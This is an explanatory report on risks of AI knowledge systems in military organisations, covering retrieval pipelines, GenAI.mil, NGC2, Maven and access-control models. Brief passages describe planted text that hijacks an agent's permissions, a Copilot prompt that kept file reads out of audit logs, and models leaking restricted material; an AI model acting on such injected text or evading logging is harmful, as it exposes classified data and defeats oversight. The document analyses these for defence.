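# Risks of AI Knowledge Systems in Military and Defence Organisations

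## How an answer reaches a military user's screen

Armed forces hold more records, messages and sensor data than their staff can read, and many now use AI to search and sort this material. A knowledge system is software that gathers an organisation's records and data to give users answers, summaries, alerts or recommendations. Some help a clerk find a regulation, while others mark possible targets on a map. A decision-support system is one that provides information or recommendations while a person formally makes the decision.

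Such a system can fail in three broad ways. It can show material to someone who should not see it. It can mislead an authorised user with a false or outdated answer, or overwhelm them with more output than anyone can check. And it can make a recommendation that the user accepts without examining it.

Most public evidence about these systems is American, partly because the US defence department (which the Trump administration has rebranded the Department of War) publicises its AI tools heavily and congressional auditors examine some of them in public. Material from Britain, NATO and other allies is scarcer.

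### Collecting and labelling the records

Suppose a logistics officer's brigade is short of generators before an exercise. She types, "Can we borrow two generators from the neighbouring brigade, and who has to approve it?" It is an ordinary question about both stock and rules.

Long before she types her question, software copies, or connects to, inventory databases, maintenance reports, regulations and messages. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) reports officials' remarks that the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and distributes supplies for the US forces, handles roughly 13 billion transactions, and that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) draws on 800 data sources across the department. In the same article, the logistics agency's chief information officer said the agency wants a single authoritative source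 in place of several systems. If two databases list different numbers of generators for the neighbouring brigade, the discrepancy carries through every later step.

Each record should also carry a classification label, which shows its secrecy level and any limits on who may receive it, such as a ban on release to foreign nationals. The United States has three levels, based on the harm that disclosure could do to national security: Confidential (damage), Secret (serious damage) and Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage). It also uses the label "controlled unclassified information" for sensitive records that are not classified, such as personnel files or contract data. Britain uses Official, Secret and Top Secret, and NATO has four levels, from NATO Restricted to Cosmic Top Secret.

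People also have a level, called a clearance, which is the highest level of classified information they are trusted to see. Even then, the need-to-know rule limits them to the information their duties require. An officer with a Secret clearance who supplies one brigade may read that brigade's Secret movement plan, but not a Secret file on informants. Need to know is much harder to write into software than clearance because it changes with every posting and task, while clearances rarely change.

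Armed forces also keep classification levels on separate networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, explained in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* that secret and top secret work needs a specialised cloud that is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to other systems. This separation gives strong protection between levels, since a search on an unclassified network cannot return a Secret document that the network does not hold. It does not enforce need to know among people on the same network. It also makes some answers incomplete. If a Secret order is about to send the neighbouring brigade abroad with all its generators, the logistics officer will not learn of it from an unclassified search.

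Traffic across the boundary may increase. In October 2026 Michael ordered a study of how commercial AI and cloud services could run on classified networks, including how vendors might access customer data there, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

### Indexing, search and ranking

A large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and produces answers by predicting likely continuations, usually writes the answer. On its own, an LLM has no access to last week's stock return or to an internal regulation outside its training data. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant documents and the LLM then writes an answer from them.

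*Didact* (Bodhankar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps for an Australian prototype of the same name, which the University of New South Wales and the firm Cyndr.ai built with a government grant. The prototype answers questions using public Australian defence documents and a database of research publications. Its software cuts every document into chunks of 1,500 characters, about the length of a long paragraph, and gives each chunk an identifier so that users can trace it. Neighbouring chunks overlap by 20 characters, or three or four words, so a chunk can end with a rule and omit the exception that follows it.

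A second model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts about similar things get similar numbers. "Loan of a generator" and "temporary transfer of power equipment" have hardly a word in common, yet their embeddings should lie close together. The system stores the embeddings in an index, and when the officer asks her question it converts the question in the same way and looks for the nearest chunks. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity. For a question vector q and a chunk vector d,

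cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖),

which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. A score of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means that the texts have little to do with each other. The software ranks the chunks by score and passes on the top few. The score reflects likeness of subject. It carries no information about whether a regulation is still in force.

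Didact applies access control before the search. The user's key determines their access level, and the software searches only that level's index. Bodhankar and colleagues had no secret documents to test this on, so they split public ones at random into "public" and "classified". The prototype therefore demonstrates the mechanism, but it was not tested on the mislabelled and partly labelled files of a real archive.

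The published scores are least encouraging for ranking. Didact put the correct source document first for 68 per cent of 50 expert-validated test questions and among the first two for 76 per cent. Most of the wrong documents were on a related theme and from the same series. The logistics officer who asked about generators could therefore get the regulation on lending vehicles. The content of the passages scored better, covering about 90 per cent of the expected answer on average, though another LLM did that scoring.

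Stock figures have to be retrieved differently, because they sit in tables and searching by similarity of meaning is a poor way to count generators. Didact has a similar problem with its publications database, which stores authors, organisations and topics as linked entries. For this database, the LLM chooses one of five fixed operations, such as finding experts by topic, and the software runs it as a structured query. To answer the officer's whole question, a system would have to choose correctly between search and query for each half, then combine the results.

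### Writing, display, decision and logging

The software now gives the LLM the officer's question and the retrieved passages, usually with an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them. The passages influence the answer, but the model can still merge two rules into one or fill a gap with something plausible, an error called hallucination. In its launch release for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, CDAO claimed that RAG and a connection to Google Search greatly reduce that risk, but it was describing its own department's product.

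The same question can also produce different answers. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, a Finnish paper for a NATO research symposium, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot which military materials would benefit from summaries. When they repeated the conversation on another day, Copilot added several new kinds of material for no apparent reason. They considered this inconsistency a major concern for any military use. Copilot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which is now old, but LLM answers still commonly vary between runs.

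The officer finally sees a short paragraph, perhaps stating that the loan is possible if a named headquarters approves. How easily she can check it depends on what the screen shows beside it. Didact has a side panel with the retrieved passages and their links, so she could open the regulation itself. She then makes the decision, which is formally hers alone, although the answer has already settled which options she is considering.

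In the last step, Didact logs each exchange with its citations and search results, so a user who returns to an old conversation can reopen the evidence behind any answer. Such a record would also help an investigator work out whether a bad decision began with a wrong inventory entry, a poor search, a claim the model made up or a careless reading. These causes are very hard to tell apart from the final answer alone.

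### Answers from documents: GenAI.mil

The part of the officer's question about approval is a task for a system that answers questions from documents. The largest public example is GenAI.mil, which the US defence department launched in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 it added military versions of Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. MeriTalk reported that both are accredited at Impact Level 5, the department's security standard for controlled unclassified information. Typical uses are paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting, according to a person familiar with OpenAI's military work cited in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

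In June 2026 the CDAO moved GAMECHANGER, an AI-supported search engine that held more than 50,000 defence policy documents, into GenAI.mil. It closed the old application on 26 June and offered a test version of the search in GenAI.mil, with the full version due later in the summer (CDAO, 2026). In an earlier announcement, its chief, Cameron Stanley, praised the advantage of "a location open to all DoW employees" (CDAO, 2026). Such wide access is a clear benefit for published policy. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a narrower tool of the same type, an Army chatbot called Staff Sgt. Star that answers recruiters' questions from a curated set of approved procedures.

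Reports of how many people use GenAI.mil conflict, mostly because they mix up different counts. In February 2026 the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported more than one million unique users. The same day, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described the platform as "used by 3 million" people, which is the number of people with access. By April the department counted 1.2 million discrete users, according to DefenseScoop (2026). In June Michael told an audience that one and a half million people were "using AI every day", and Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reported 1.5 million daily users.

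That reading is hard to reconcile with the department's written statements. CDAO's release of 26 June said that over 1.6 million personnel "have used" the platform, so Michael's remark, taken literally, would mean that nearly everyone who had ever tried GenAI.mil came back every day. The 1.5 million fits much better as a cumulative count of users, which stood at more than 1.7 million on 31 August, over half of a workforce of about three million. On 24 September, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed the figure in its title to a top department official. That figure agrees with the August total only if some 300,000 people joined in under four weeks or if the two counts cover different things.

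### A shared picture: NGC2

The officer may prefer to see the generators on a map. Soldiers call a single display that combines reports from many sources a common operating picture, and the US Army is building a system to provide one, called Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, describes the system's four layers. The transport layer consists of the radios and satellite links that move information between users. The infrastructure layer supplies computing and storage, with or without a connection to the cloud. The data layer gives all applications a common source of data, and the application layer holds the tools that soldiers see. A report on a generator's position would travel over a radio link, be stored locally, enter the common data source and appear as a symbol on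 a screen.

That symbol comes with no text and no cited passage for the user to open. Whether she can tell this morning's position from one that is three days old depends on how the application draws the symbol.

NGC2 is much newer than its publicity might suggest. The Army has tried it mainly with two divisions, the 4th and the 25th Infantry. In June 2026 it settled on a common data layer under the defence firm Anduril, with the software companies Palantir and Raft as partners, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). After an exercise in January and February 2026, the Army's own evaluators judged the transport layer resilient but noted that the exercise had not stressed it to full capacity. They left interrupted and degraded connections between the data layer and the cloud for later tests. An internal Army memo from 2025 criticised the early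 prototype's security.

The Army has a tentative goal of equipping 11 divisions and four corps with the system by the end of fiscal year 2032, and it put costs through fiscal year 2026 at about $3.3 billion. GAO found no detailed schedule showing which units would receive the system and when, and no estimate of its lifetime cost. The department accepted both criticisms.

### Recommendations: Maven

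The third kind of system proposes what to do. For the logistics officer, this might be a ranked list of brigades to borrow from, with the travel time for each. The best-known military example, Maven Smart System, ranks weapons against targets. Palantir builds it for the US military, and it grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to analyse drone video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how it works. Computer-vision models find possible targets in satellite or drone imagery and draw a yellow box around each one. The user selects a target, and an algorithm proposes available aircraft or weapons and ranks them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects without leaving the system.

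LLMs were added later and let analysts ask questions in ordinary language, work with documents they have uploaded and look for patterns across thousands of detections. One function uses a library of disclosure policy to help staff decide which intelligence they may release to allies. Anthropic's Claude had supplied the LLM functions up to the time of CSIS's account. By then Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out over limits on military use, and CSIS could not establish which model would replace Claude.

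Public accounts differ on how much Maven's recommendations influence the choice of targets. Michael said in June 2026 that specialists still draw up target lists "independent of AI", and that AI advises on timing, weather and the position of friendly forces. The demonstrations that CSIS describes, however, start with a target that the AI detected. Both accounts may be accurate if planners list fixed targets in advance and the software finds mobile ones as they appear. Neither source confirms that the work is divided this way.

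Maven's current number of users is also partly guesswork. It had more than 20,000 in May 2025. CSIS puts the current figure at roughly 80,000 by extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months, but nobody has published a count. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that all US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations in a region or field, use it. US forces relied on it in the strikes on Iran, and CSIS lists NATO allies among its users. Stanley is now extending Maven to supply chains, force readiness and budgets, partly because the Iran war showed the need for a 90-day view of munitions stocks. A logistics officer's question may therefore end up in the same system as a targeting officer's.

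Elsewhere in NATO, public evidence on LLMs points mostly to research. Johansson and Riihonen describe one alliance group that studied the models' grasp of military jargon and another that is working out military uses. They were sceptical about logistics, finding it unclear whether LLMs add much to the inventory software armed forces already have.

### Why armed forces want these systems

The first argument for AI knowledge systems is that military organisations collect more material than their analysts can review. The technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the firm's imagery. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody watched the footage. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering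 data and 3 per cent analysing it. An organisation in that position already makes decisions without having read the material it holds, so even a search tool with known faults may well be an improvement.

Answers also need to arrive in time. Some weapon parts take two to five years to buy and deliver, according to the Defense Logistics Agency's information chief, so a forecast that reveals a shortage a year earlier is very useful. Stanley told a conference in Washington that commanders now receive new satellite images within minutes instead of hours, with detected targets already marked, and that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, Defense One reported.

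Nearly all of the many claims that these tools save time come from people with a stake in them. CDAO says GAMECHANGER often cuts research from months to hours. Michael, illustrating what users might say, described a report to Congress that once took 200 hours of staff time and now takes five. In November 2026, Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, gave more specific figures for two tools his own team had built. He said one cut a cyber task at the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15, and the other cut a reporting process for World Cup security from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. The figures may still be right, but somebody has to check a draft report to Congress, and it is unclear whether Michael's five hours include the checking.

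An assessment quoted by CSIS found that the US 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024, matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Even a much smaller reduction in staff would explain the enthusiasm for such systems. However, the assessment compares exercises with a war, and it measures how much work a cell gets through, not how many of its targets were right. Twenty people also have far fewer hours than 2,000 to check those targets.

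## How access rules are enforced and how they fail

A search across all of an organisation's files is useful because it finds records the user did not know existed, but she will have no right to read some of them. People use clearance and need to know to decide who may read a record. Software needs the same rules in a form it can compute, and armed forces have worked on that problem since the early 1970s.

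### Levels, roles and attributes

In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who worked at the MITRE Corporation for the US Air Force, published a mathematical model for computers shared by people with different clearances. Its two best-known rules are that a user may not read a record above their own level and may not write to a record below it. The rule on reading restates what a clearance means. The rule on writing stops a person, or a malicious program running under their name, from copying a Secret paragraph into an unclassified file that anyone can open.

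Levels alone cannot express need to know, so the model adds categories, such as a region or a weapons programme. A label then consists of a level and a set of categories, and a user may read a record only if

level(user) ≥ level(record) and categories(record) ⊆ categories(user).

A user can read a record only if their clearance is at least as high as the record's classification and they hold all of its categories. An officer with a Top Secret clearance and the category "Baltic" therefore cannot read a Secret record in the category "Korea". A user can write to a record only if its classification is at least as high as their clearance and its categories include all of theirs. The model also includes a list of which users may open which files, because two people with identical labels may have different duties.

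The rule on writing is awkward to apply to an LLM. An answer drawn from one unclassified passage and one Secret passage must be classified Secret and carry the categories of both. A briefing that quotes the answer then becomes Secret too. Over a few years, applying the rule strictly moves more and more harmless text up to the highest level, and only specially trusted people or programs may lower its classification. Reviewing the text for this takes up staff time that the tool was supposed to save.

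Role-based access control grants access by job role. David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn of the US standards institute NIST formalised it in 1992. An administrator gives the role "brigade supply officer" the right to read stock returns, and whoever holds the post has that right until they leave it. This suits armed forces, where people change posts every few years but the duties stay with the post. It becomes clumsy when access also depends on the exercise or the network. Fifty brigades with 20 jobs each on four networks could need 4,000 roles, and administrators may be tempted to create broader roles instead.

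Attribute-based access control compares attributes of the user, the record and the situation at the moment of the request. In general form, the decision is

access = f(user, record, purpose, situation),

where f returns either "permit" or "deny". Take the logistics officer who wants to borrow two generators, and suppose she asks for the neighbouring brigade's equipment return, a Secret record open only to her own country's forces. Her attributes are a Secret clearance, her nationality and a supply post. The record's attributes are its level, its nationality limit and its subject, equipment holdings. Her purpose is to plan a loan for a particular exercise, and the situation is that both brigades are taking part and that she is using an approved computer on the Secret network. A sensible policy requires all of these to match. They do, so the software opens the record. The day after the exercise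 ends, the same request fails, although nothing about her or the record has changed. A request for the neighbouring brigade's disciplinary files would have failed from the start, because their subject has nothing to do with supply.

Somebody has to keep each of those attributes up to date. If the personnel office enters her next transfer three weeks late, the function will give the wrong answer for three weeks. Purpose is the hardest attribute to verify, because often the only evidence for it is what the user says.

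Attribute checks are also central to zero trust, a security approach in which a system verifies the user, the device and the permission at each request, even when the request comes from inside the network. Slides by Resnick (2025), who directs the US defence department's zero-trust office, give fiscal year 2027 as the date for a basic "target" level on unclassified and Secret IT systems and 2032 for an advanced level. The department has introduced AI tools well before those dates.

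### When software reads for the user

Bell and LaPadula's rules govern a user who opens a file. In a knowledge system, software has already read and copied the file, so the file's restrictions must still apply to the indexed copy and to any answer written from it.

American classified documents normally carry a marking on each paragraph as well as on the page. Software that cuts text at a fixed length, as the Australian prototype Didact does, can separate part of a paragraph from its marking. The safe remedy is to give every chunk the document's highest label, but this also hides harmless paragraphs. Giving each chunk the label of its own paragraph keeps more text available, but it works only if the authors marked every paragraph correctly.

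A file can also contain more than its author noticed. In February 2022 a British defence official emailed a spreadsheet outside government systems, believing it listed about 150 Afghans who had applied for relocation. It contained personal information connected with 18,714 applicants. AI played no part in this, but indexing software reads hidden rows as well as visible ones. A label based on what the author could see may therefore be wrong for the full contents that the system indexes.

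Labels also change after indexing. The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a policy change affects every chunk. If a headquarters narrows the audience for a 200-page order, the system has to update hundreds of chunks and find any summaries it made from them.

Search software usually logs in to databases through its own service account. That account must be able to read whatever any user might ask for, so it has wider rights than almost any single person. If the software checks only that the user has logged in, a clerk can read the general's files by asking about them. Computer scientists call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its own legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. The usual remedy is to send the user's identity with every query, so that the database can block requests for data the user may not see.

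Saved answers create a similar gap. To reduce computing costs, a system may save the answer to a common question and return it when someone asks again. If the system matches only the wording of the question, the second person receives an answer based on records the first person was allowed to see, even if the second person is not. The system must also match permissions, and discard a saved answer when a user loses access to one of its sources.

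*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that software should check the permissions of everyone in a conversation. If Bob emails Alice and copies in Charlie, the software may draw on a document only if all three may read it. The paper extends this rule to models that an organisation has trained further on its own files, so everyone in the conversation must have the right to read every file used in that training. A headquarters with many compartments would have to either train a separate model for each audience or avoid training on restricted files altogether.

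Agents plan and carry out several steps by themselves, so they can read files far removed from what the user asked for. Defence staff had built 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil by late April 2026, according to *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, an article from the Special Operations Association of America. An agent that inherits all of its creator's access rights may open her personnel files while compiling a stock report, and a colleague who uses the same agent may then receive the result. An attacker could exploit the same rights by planting text that the agent mistakes for an instruction. Narrow, temporary permissions for each task limit the damage. When an agent follows links from one entry to another, the software has to repeat the access check at every link. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence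 called Retrieval Pivot that does this.

In January 2026 Microsoft detected that Microsoft 365 Copilot, its commercial office assistant, was summarising emails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, even when the organisation had a policy to keep Copilot away from them. The trade publication BleepingComputer reported the fault in February. Microsoft attributed it to a code error and said that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. That limits the harm considerably, since the folders belonged to the users themselves. The error is still worrying because an administrator who checked the labels and the policy would have found both set correctly.

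An access log is often the only way to discover a fault in how access rules are enforced. In 2025 Zack Korman of the security firm Pistachio found that if a user asked Copilot to summarise a file and not link to it in the response, the audit log might not record that Copilot had read the file. Microsoft fixed this that August. To be useful to an investigator, a log must record which passages the software retrieved and under whose permissions, including passages that never appeared on the screen.

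### Filtering before or after the search

Software can check a user's permissions before or after it searches. Suppose a user is allowed to see 30 per cent of the records and the software filters its top ten results after the search. If relevance and permission are unrelated, three results remain on average. About 3 per cent of searches (0.7¹⁰) return nothing, even though there may be relevant records further down the list that the user is allowed to see. To leave ten results on average, the software would have to fetch about 33, or 1,000 for a user allowed to see only 1 per cent of the records.

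In practice, relevance and permission are related. A supply officer asks mostly about supply, where she has wide access rights, so she would usually keep more than three. She would do worst on questions at the edge of her job, which are the ones a search tool should help with most.

Filtering before the search limits it to records the user is permitted to see, and it should return ten of them whenever ten exist. This method relies on accurate, current labels. A record with an outdated label may be missing from the user's results or appear when it should not.

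The two methods also differ in security. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls filtering after the search "insufficient alone", because the database has already returned the forbidden chunk and only one filter keeps it from the model. Its worked example, an insurance claims office, filters on attributes both before and after the search and keeps the most restricted class of data in a separate store. Didact likewise keeps a separate index for each access level.

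A few separate indexes add little overhead, but enforcing need-to-know this way would require a great many. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) points out that if every role has its own index, the system must store a document shared by 40 roles 40 times. A single common index saves the space, but most of the search effort goes to records the user cannot read, and the search misses permitted ones unless it fetches extra results.

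*HONEYBEE* (2025) treats this as an optimisation problem. It divides the documents into partitions that make the average search as fast as possible, within a limit on storage and a minimum level of recall. Recall is the share of the best permitted results from an exhaustive search that the faster search also finds. At 95 per cent recall, the search misses on average one in 20 of the records that a user should have received, with no on-screen warning that they are missing.

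Tests of these methods suggest that the database, not the language model, should make access decisions. The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) reports an experiment by Budigi and Sirigiri in which the database engine checked permissions row by row. Leakage between customers sharing the database fell from 0.2 per cent to zero across 1,000 queries. If the rate is the share of queries that leaked, leaks fell from two to none. That alone is weak evidence, because a system still leaking at the old rate would show no leaks in 1,000 queries about one time in seven. A better reason for confidence is that the check is deterministic, so if the labels are correct, the engine refuses the same request every time.

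Models do far worse when they have to decide what to reveal. *Contextual Candour* (2026) tested models that were given a mix of sensitive and ordinary material, along with a policy on what each reader's role allowed. On one test set, the small open model Qwen-2.5-14B had a leakage rate of 46.5 per cent with instructions alone. The rate was 33.8 per cent when the same model checked its own draft, 10.4 per cent when the stronger GPT-5.1 checked it, and 6.3 per cent with reinforcement learning. The best models of late 2026 would probably leak less, but even 1 per cent would be far too high for a platform with more than a million users if the model's judgement were the only safeguard.

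*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a "policy enforcement point", a component that rechecks permissions after the search and removes individual restricted entries before the text reaches the LLM. This helps when a permitted document contains a forbidden name. It cannot stop the model from inferring restricted facts from permitted passages, a limit that *Permit* (2026) notes for document filters and redaction in general.

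Xu and colleagues reviewed 135 studies and found that those on confidentiality measure leakage in incompatible units, and that there is no standard test for comparing defences. Buyers will therefore find it hard to compare products using these studies. Armed forces that want to know how much a product leaks will have to test it on their own records and labels.

### The NGC2 memo of September 2025

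The early prototype of NGC2, the US Army's new command-and-control system, did not enforce even the oldest of these rules. The Army had awarded Anduril a $100 million contract for the prototype, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms as partners. Some months later, on 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology chief responsible for authorising the prototype, signed a blunt internal memo about its security. Breaking Defense first reported the memo, and Reuters described it in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025).

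Chiulli found that any authorised user could open all applications and data, regardless of clearance or operational need. "We cannot control who sees what," the memo says. The software checked only that the user had an account. *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*, a report on the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, adds that the prototype had no role-based access control, contrary to the Pentagon's zero-trust principles.

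The prototype also kept no log of what users did. This made the open access much more serious, because the Army could not have determined afterwards whether anyone had misused that access.

Chiulli's other main complaint was that outside firms' applications ran on the platform without an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code. Three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment, some of which may have been trivial. Chiulli judged that an adversary might gain "persistent undetectable access" and wanted the Army to treat the system as "very high risk". He also complained of "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", as quoted in Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

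Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said there were no vulnerabilities in its platform. According to *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025), Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the Army had helped the vendor triage and mitigate the problems. On 3 October he told Reuters that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities and that many fixes had taken days or weeks. The Army's next exercise with the prototype went ahead on 15 September, ten days after the memo.

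These replies are compatible with what Chiulli wrote, because Palantir answered only for its own platform, while he had assessed the whole system, including the applications it hosted. Engineers may also plausibly have patched faulty code within weeks. Limiting each user to the right records takes longer, because somebody has to label the data first, and the Army seemed further from finishing that work. GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2* reported that in mid-October 2025 Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, the Army's head of communications and networks, was still asking, "How do we get attribute-based access control?" In *Accelerating Transformation*, Marino's (2026) Army article about a conference panel that same week listed data access control among the concerns that still needed work.

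By the Army's large desert exercise in July 2026, NGC2 had combined more than 40 applications behind one interface. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* gives the officials' account of the new controls. Every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it joins the system, and security teams keep scanning it afterwards. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and quarantined it automatically. Soldiers had complained about typing long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles, so vendors redesigned the software to let soldiers log in once.

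These measures directly address the criticism of unassessed applications, and the monitoring is a clear improvement on a system without logs. But the memo's most serious finding concerned which records a soldier may open, and of these measures only the log-in controls that. The Army may well have fixed this problem too, but its public statements do not confirm it.

Enforcing access rules will depend heavily on the data layer, where NGC2 has to apply most limits on individual records. Lawrence (2026) reports in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* that the corps is getting only the transport and infrastructure layers for now, while I Corps is due to get the full system, starting with software in October 2026. The Army is also adding applications, each of which needs its own limits on what it may read. Ceder (2026) reports in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command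 and control software* that the Army awarded nine companies contracts worth $93.6 million for these applications in October.

### Misuse of access already granted

Better software permissions might not have stopped Jack Teixeira, who was responsible for the best-known recent leak of American secrets. Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, held a Top Secret clearance because he maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit. From 2022 he shared classified intelligence, much of it about the war in Ukraine, with a group on the chat service Discord. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in November 2024.

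His clearance and account were valid, but he had no need to know the content, since a technician can keep a network running without reading the intelligence reports on it. The Air Force's inspector general reported in December 2023 that supervisors had seen him taking notes on classified material and looking at intelligence unrelated to his work. They told him to stop, but some of them deliberately withheld the full details from security officials. The unit had also encouraged its technicians to attend intelligence briefings, which made it less clear what they needed to know.

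An attribute-based rule that took account of his duties might have refused many of his searches. Such a rule would be less effective against administrators who need technical control of the whole system, so for them an organisation depends on logs and on someone who reads them. *Protection Is Not One Event* points out that a score of zero for unauthorised retrieval does not measure what an authorised user then does with the text.

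A modern knowledge system could have summarised hundreds of reports for Teixeira in the time he needed to copy out a few by hand. But if someone had switched logging on, it would also have kept a record of his questions in plain language. A network technician who repeatedly asks about Ukrainian casualties is easier to notice than one who opens a series of numbered files.

### Sharing with allies

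Coalition records also need a limit on which countries may receive them. Two NATO standards put such limits in a form that software can read. STANAG 4774 sets the format of a confidentiality label, which gives the policy it follows (NATO's or a nation's), the classification level and any categories. A reader must match at least one value in each permissive category, such as a release list, and all the values in each restrictive category. STANAG 4778 covers how software attaches the label to the data. The software can also add a digital signature so that any later change to the label or the data can be detected.

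A signature on a whole file cannot be used to verify a single chunk of it, so indexing software has to write and sign a new label for each chunk. Otherwise, the protection ends when the file enters the index. There is little public evidence on how consistently allied systems label and sign chunks.

Combining passages also shrinks the audience. If one passage may go to the United States, Britain and Canada and another to the United States, Britain and Australia, an answer based on both may go only to the United States and Britain. If an answer draws on ten passages, each cleared for a different group of NATO's 32 members, very few readers may be left. The system could instead write a separate answer for each nation from the passages open to it. A Canadian and an Australian officer in the same headquarters could then receive different answers to the same question without knowing why.

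Classification levels differ between countries. Britain dropped its Confidential level in 2014, so an American Confidential record has no direct British equivalent. If the software treats it as Secret, some British staff who need it will not find it. If the software treats it as Official, the record has less protection than its owner intended.

Even when access rules are translated perfectly, the information's owner still depends on other organisations to enforce them. Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval officer in Halifax, was authorised to use Stone Ghost, a network on which the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence. He sold material from it to Russian military intelligence for more than four years, until his arrest in January 2012. Cases like his give every partner a reason to share less.

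### The cost of too much restriction

Blocking an entire tool is the bluntest form of access control. NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot that the US Air Force launched in 2024 for unclassified work, had about 700,000 users across the Pentagon. The Army blocked it in April 2025 over "cybersecurity and data governance", SOAA reports, a concern about how the tool handled data rather than an allegation that it had leaked any. The Air Force later retired the chatbot in favour of GenAI.mil. Users and experts promptly raised fears that the replacement could leak data, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*.

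A ban can also push people towards less secure tools. Emelia Probasco, a former Pentagon official, argued that GenAI.mil improved security because some defence staff had "probably" been using AI on their home computers before it arrived. She was guessing about the numbers, but her reasoning is plausible. The Army can log and restrict the use of an approved chatbot, but it cannot see what staff do on private accounts.

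Labels can also be too restrictive. In August 2026, CNN's Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the Pentagon and US Central Command, which ran the war with Iran, were applying restrictions normally meant for highly sensitive information to basic facts and planning details. The military services had typically shared such details widely to coordinate operations. One source said that when officials keep the services apart, "we don't amplify each other's strengths and cover each other's weaknesses". The sources also said that Central Command had shared the findings of interviews about a mistaken strike with only a handful of officers, although commanders still ordering strikes could have learned from them.

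The sources were anonymous and critical of their leaders, and the article does not identify an operation that failed because of the restrictions. There may have been sound wartime reasons for some of the restrictions. But the sources used to receive the information and described a change from normal practice, so their complaint deserves some weight.

A knowledge system would reproduce such restrictions and make them harder to notice. Suppose two services plan to use the same tanker aircraft on the same night, and each has restricted its plan. A planner who telephones the other service will at least learn that it can't discuss the matter. If she asks an AI system instead, it searches only the records she may see and gives a fluent answer that the aircraft are free. According to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), soldiers at the July 2026 exercise said that some NGC2 applications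 did not show all the data they needed. The cause might have been permissions, design or a poor connection, and soldiers would have had trouble telling which from the screen.

American policy has moved between wider sharing and tighter restriction. The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that agencies had failed to pool what they knew before the attacks, and urged them to replace "need to know" with a culture of sharing. Wider sharing then gave Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, access to some 250,000 diplomatic cables, which she copied in 2010. The State Department responded by cutting the military network off from its cable database. Leaks lead to investigations and prison sentences, but hardly anyone counts the plans that went wrong because a colleague's record was missing. An organisation that revises its rules after each incident will therefore tend to tighten them,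 whether or not that makes it safer.

One partial remedy is for the system to tell the user that it has withheld relevant material and whom to ask for it. This works for a tanker schedule but not for an informant's file, whose very existence is secret. Hospitals use another remedy, called break-glass access, in which a doctor opens a restricted record in an emergency, gives a reason and answers for it in a later review. A headquarters could sensibly allow this for the positions of friendly troops, where a delay may kill people, but not for informants' names, because a review cannot undo the disclosure.

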